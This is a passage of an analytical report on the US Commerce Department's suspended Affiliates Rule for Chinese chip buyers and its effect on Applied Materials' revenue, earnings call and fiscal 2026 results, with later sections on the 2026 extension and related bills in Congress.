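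The United States suspended a rule that was already blocking sales, while China's controls on foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect. The April controls were not part of the exchange. The US suspension also went further than a deal with China required. Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden pointed out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that it covered affiliates of listed companies from every country. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's argument that it needed the rule to stop listed companies everywhere from buying through subsidiaries.

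### How the stay works

BIS suspended the rule with a stay, which takes a rule out of force for a set period without repealing it. The 2025 notice suspended the rule through 9 November 2026 and restored its license requirements indefinitely from 10 November. If trade talks had broken down, the rule would have returned on that date without further action by BIS. If BIS had repealed the rule instead, it would have had to write and publish a new one to bring back the 50% test.

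During the stay, as before the rule, ownership alone did not trigger a license requirement. But the stay began on 10 November 2025, so it did not by itself excuse unlicensed sales during the previous six weeks. Egan and colleagues advised companies to spend the year filling gaps in what they knew about their customers' owners, partly because the rule had broad bipartisan support.

If the rule returns as written, it could be harsher than before for some joint ventures. The temporary license that let suppliers keep selling to certain ventures with American or allied partners was set to expire in 2025. Those suppliers would need individual licenses unless BIS issued a new general one.

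### The results call of 13 November 2025

Applied Materials reported its fourth-quarter results three days after the suspension began. Its executives did not mention the rule or the forecast $600 million revenue loss in their prepared remarks, so investors had to rely on their answers to analysts' questions.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how much of the "$600 million BIS headwind" would fall in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. According to AlphaStreet, Brice Hill, the finance chief, replied that the $110 million of products that had not shipped in October would ship in the quarter ending in January. The company's revenue forecast for that quarter, $6.85 billion plus or minus $500 million, already included them. He said the $600 million was "still a good estimate" for the rest of the fiscal year. He gave no quarterly breakdown because the company was still settling delivery dates.

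In this exchange, Hill was describing sales that the company could make again. The word "headwind" suggests a loss still to come, and out of context Hill seems to confirm it. Siddarth S and Chakravarty, however, also wrote the next day that the suspension would "re-enable" about $600 million in sales. An account that treats the $600 million as revenue the company went on to lose in fiscal 2026 therefore relies on a forecast that the suspension had superseded.

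Their article also wrongly attributed the company's forecast of lower Chinese spending in 2026 to US export curbs. On the call, Hill attributed it to "digestion", the industry's term for a period when factories put recently bought machines to use before ordering more. Gary Dickerson, the chief executive, said he did not expect significant changes to the restrictions.

Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether $600 million was too low. He reasoned that Chinese customers had rushed to buy before earlier bans and would now try to get as much equipment as possible, as fast as they could. He also asked whether Applied Materials was taking production slots from other customers to serve the Chinese ones.

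Hill's answer was mainly about timing. The machines behind the $110 million were finished, but the company had not been building the others because it "didn't know we would be able to ship them". It now had to obtain parts, build the machines and agree on dates with the buyers. He said the buyers might want to move quickly, but investors should allow for the time it takes to make a machine and assume the sales would be spread through the year.

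That explains why the sales could not all come back at once, but it does not settle whether customers would eventually order more than $600 million. Hill also did not say whether their orders would displace anyone else's. Arcuri's question was reasonable because the buyers knew that the rule might return in a year. Later in the call, Hill admitted that the company had wrongly predicted a Chinese slowdown two years in a row and might be surprised again. By its call for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the company expected its Chinese revenue to grow that calendar year. It had probably been too cautious about China again, but that does not show that the customers affected by the rule were the reason.

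Joe Quatrochi of Wells Fargo asked about service, which he assumed could restart almost immediately. Hill said some of the $600 million was service but thought most of it was equipment. Most of the recovery therefore depended on machines the company had yet to build.

### Whether the total was $600 million or $710 million

Hill's answers left some doubt about whether the $600 million included the $110 million. In its Form 8-K, Applied Materials had forecast a loss of $110 million in fiscal 2025 and, "in addition", $600 million in fiscal 2026, for a total of $710 million. Hill's reply to Arya is consistent with that total. But when Arcuri asked about a total of $600 million, Hill said that $110 million would ship in the first quarter and "the balance" would follow, which could mean that only $490 million was left. Siddarth S and Chakravarty also gave $600 million as the figure for the full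 fiscal year.

| Reading | First quarter of fiscal 2026 | Rest of fiscal 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sums are separate | $110 million | $600 million | $710 million |
| The $110 million is part of the $600 million | $110 million | $490 million | $600 million |

The first reading is more likely because the company wrote the Form 8-K in advance and assigned the two sums to different years, whereas Hill was answering questions live. Either way, the difference is only about 0.3% of the company's fiscal 2026 revenue.

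### The share price and the job cuts

Applied Materials' shares were at $223.31 in the last minutes of trading on 13 November, before the results came out, according to Associated Press' *Applied Materials* (2025). That was 28 cents below their close on 2 October, just before the company published its estimates. The shares fell 5%, or about $11 each, before the market opened on 14 November, which cut the company's market value by nearly $9 billion.

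The shares fell more on the morning after the company said it could make the sales than they had when it said it would lose them. Investors probably already knew about the suspension, which Bessent had announced two weeks earlier, and were reacting to the rest of the outlook. The company expected less spending in China and no strong growth until the second half of calendar 2026. Like the after-hours fall in October, the drop is weak evidence of what most investors thought. At least three brokerages raised their price targets after the results.

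In October, while the rule was in force, the company also cut about 4% of its workforce. Siddarth S and Chakravarty linked the cuts to export restrictions in general. Hill said on the call that they resulted from a long program to make the company faster and more productive. The forecast loss, about 2% of annual revenue, was probably not the main reason for cuts of that size, although it may have made the decision easier.

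### Fiscal 2026 revenue

Fiscal 2026 began on 27 October 2025, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026), so the Affiliates Rule was in force for only the first two weeks of the fiscal year. If the forecast loss of $600 million were spread evenly over the year, those two weeks would account for about $23 million, and the company may have delivered the affected products late rather than lost the sales.

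In February, Applied Materials (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $7.01 billion, $160 million above the midpoint of its forecast. It had record revenue from DRAM equipment and from services and spare parts. Renewed service for the affected Chinese factories may have contributed to the services record, but the service business was growing anyway.

Full-year revenue rose 21%, or about $6.1 billion, to $34.45 billion. That increase was ten times the loss that the company had forecast from the rule. Growth was fastest in the fourth quarter, when revenue rose 53% to $10.41 billion. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributed the fourth-quarter growth to demand driven by AI. If the company had lost $600 million of that year's revenue, revenue would still have grown about 19%.

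The rule may even have slightly raised Applied's revenue growth in fiscal 2026. If the $110 million of delayed products shipped in the first quarter as planned, that revenue moved from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026. Without the delay, growth would have been about 20.6% instead of 21.4%.

It is unclear how much of the $600 million Applied Materials eventually recovered. A shortfall of that size would be hard to see in total revenue, which rose by $6.1 billion. Sales in China are not a much better guide, because they include many customers the rule never affected.

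Even with a figure for sales to the affected customers, the exact value of the suspension would be uncertain, because it also depends on whether Applied Materials had spare capacity. In November 2026, according to 金融界, Dickerson told analysts that AI's growth depended on how fast the chip industry could expand, and that the company was working more closely with customers and suppliers to coordinate capacity. If Applied Materials was selling every machine it could make by then, other buyers would have used the capacity taken up by the Chinese orders, and losing those orders would have cost it less than $600 million. If it had capacity to spare and Chinese customers rushed to buy, as Arcuri expected, the suspension could have been worth more.

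### The extension to January 2027

The two governments extended the trade truce on 23 September 2026, in the week of a Trump-Xi summit in Washington. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) called the extension "only a short one". The Bureau of Industry and Security put its part into effect with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension.

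The summary of the notice extends the suspension "through" 10 January 2027, but the paragraph that sets the dates suspends the rule "until" 10 January. The rule would return on 11 January under the first wording and could return on 10 January under the second. Because 10 January is a Sunday, few shipments are likely to depend on the difference, but a cautious exporter would treat Saturday 9 January as the last safe day.

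BIS did not consider the public comments on the Affiliates Rule when it extended the suspension, and left them for later rulemaking. It has therefore not answered the objections to the burden of tracing owners, or its own question about whether the threshold should be lower than 50%. Unless BIS acts before the suspension ends, the rule will take effect again in its 2025 form.

China took matching steps on the day BIS published its notice. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that China had extended by two months its suspension of additional tariffs, special port fees, export controls on 16 American entities, and measures against 11 companies on its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign firms. China also extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls until January.

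China will also keep its near-total ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). If neither side extends its suspension again, the Affiliates Rule would return more than two weeks before that ban.

Two months leaves little time to deliver large machines that are made to order. Hill said in 2025 that the company would need the rest of the fiscal year to build and deliver the affected equipment. An affected factory that ordered a new machine in November 2026 could not count on receiving it before the rule returned, which may deter some orders even while the sales are legal. Spare parts and service are less of a problem because suppliers can provide them quickly.

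The suspension ends during the first quarter of Applied Materials' fiscal 2027, for which the company forecast revenue of $11.1 billion, plus or minus $500 million. The quarter runs into late January, so if the rule returned, it would apply to only the last few weeks. At the October 2025 rate of $27.5 million a week, two weeks would reduce revenue by $55 million, well within the forecast's margin, and the larger effect would come in later quarters.

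Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that they still had major disputes over AI chips and export controls. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. In early December the suspension was still due to end on 10 January.

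### Moves in Congress

Some members of Congress want to require the rule by law rather than leave the decision to BIS. Representative Keith Self proposed a 50% test in July 2025, more than two months before BIS adopted one. Under his bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4530* (2025), the Commerce Secretary "shall" apply the license requirements to affiliates that are at least 50% owned by listed companies, counting direct and indirect stakes together. That wording would make it much harder for a president to trade the rule away in negotiations. The day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said his committee wanted to write it into law, according to Inside Trade's *Foreign Affairs chair* (2025).

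A separate House bill, H.R. 6331, would extend export controls to Chinese companies that the Defense Department has identified as military companies, and to their majority-owned affiliates, according to a summary by congress.wiki. It could therefore cover chip factories whose owners are not on BIS's lists.

*Senate Joint Resolution 112* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), introduced on 5 March 2026, would cancel the one-year suspension under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets Congress overturn an agency's rule by a simple majority in each chamber and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule afterwards. The president can veto such a resolution, and Trump would have had an obvious reason to, because the suspension was part of his agreement with Xi. BIS could hardly have extended the suspension in November 2026 if either this resolution or Self's bill had become law.
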